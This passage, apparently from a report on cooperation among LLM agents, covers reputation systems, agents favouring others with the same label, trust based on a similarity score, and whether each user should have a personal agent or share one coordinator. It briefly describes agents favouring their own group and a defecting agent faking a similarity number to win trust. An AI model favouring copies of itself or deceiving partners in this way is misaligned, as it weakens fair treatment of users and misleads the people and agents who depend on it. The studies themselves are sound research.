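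Most experimental reputation systems for agents attach reputations to the agent's own name. In Ren, Fu and colleagues' system, a reputation includes the agent's name and identifier, the scenario and the role the agent was playing, since a reliable investor may be an unreliable trustee. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* includes a simulated marketplace in which gossip raised the traders' total payoffs. Agents in both systems act for themselves, so neither system has to decide whether to blame an agent, its operator or its user.

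Agents may extend one agent's reputation to others with the same label, whatever the official record is attached to. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 15 models in groups with visible labels. When favouring someone required a sacrifice, agents running on 11 of the models favoured their own group more after a shared history, and the effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off. It extended to strangers who had the same label but no part in that history. If labels such as a model's or operator's name work similarly, one agent's conduct could affect how others treat agents that share its label but have never met it.

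Agents may also respond to similarity without a record of a partner's behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents saw only a single number for how similar a partner was to them, not the behaviour behind it, and this signal could induce cooperation. It might let copies of a model trust each other immediately, but it would also give a defector a reason to fake the number, much as Frank's cheats gain by learning to look honest.

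### One agent for each user

If people who share a calendar, a budget or a computer each have a personal agent, those agents will have competing instructions. *Worse Together* (2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that coordinated for everyone, in cases where users' requests conflicted in subtle ways over shared resources. Group outcomes were worse when each user had their own agent.

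The running example suggests one reason. A coordinator that counts everybody's points will always have one user give up 6 so that another gains 15. Ada's own agent will give up the 6 points only if it cares about Ben or expects a return, and if Ben's agent is new, Ada's agent has no record on which to base that expectation.

But selfishness may not be the main cause. The conflicts were subtle, so agents could have missed them. *Worse Together* also cites earlier work in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, even among agents that mostly shared a goal. Better records would help with selfish agents but not with agents that fail to notice a conflict.

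A single coordinator also has to be acceptable to all its users. Ada gives up 6 points today because the coordinator will presumably have someone give up points for her later. To check that it does, she needs to see how it has treated its other users.
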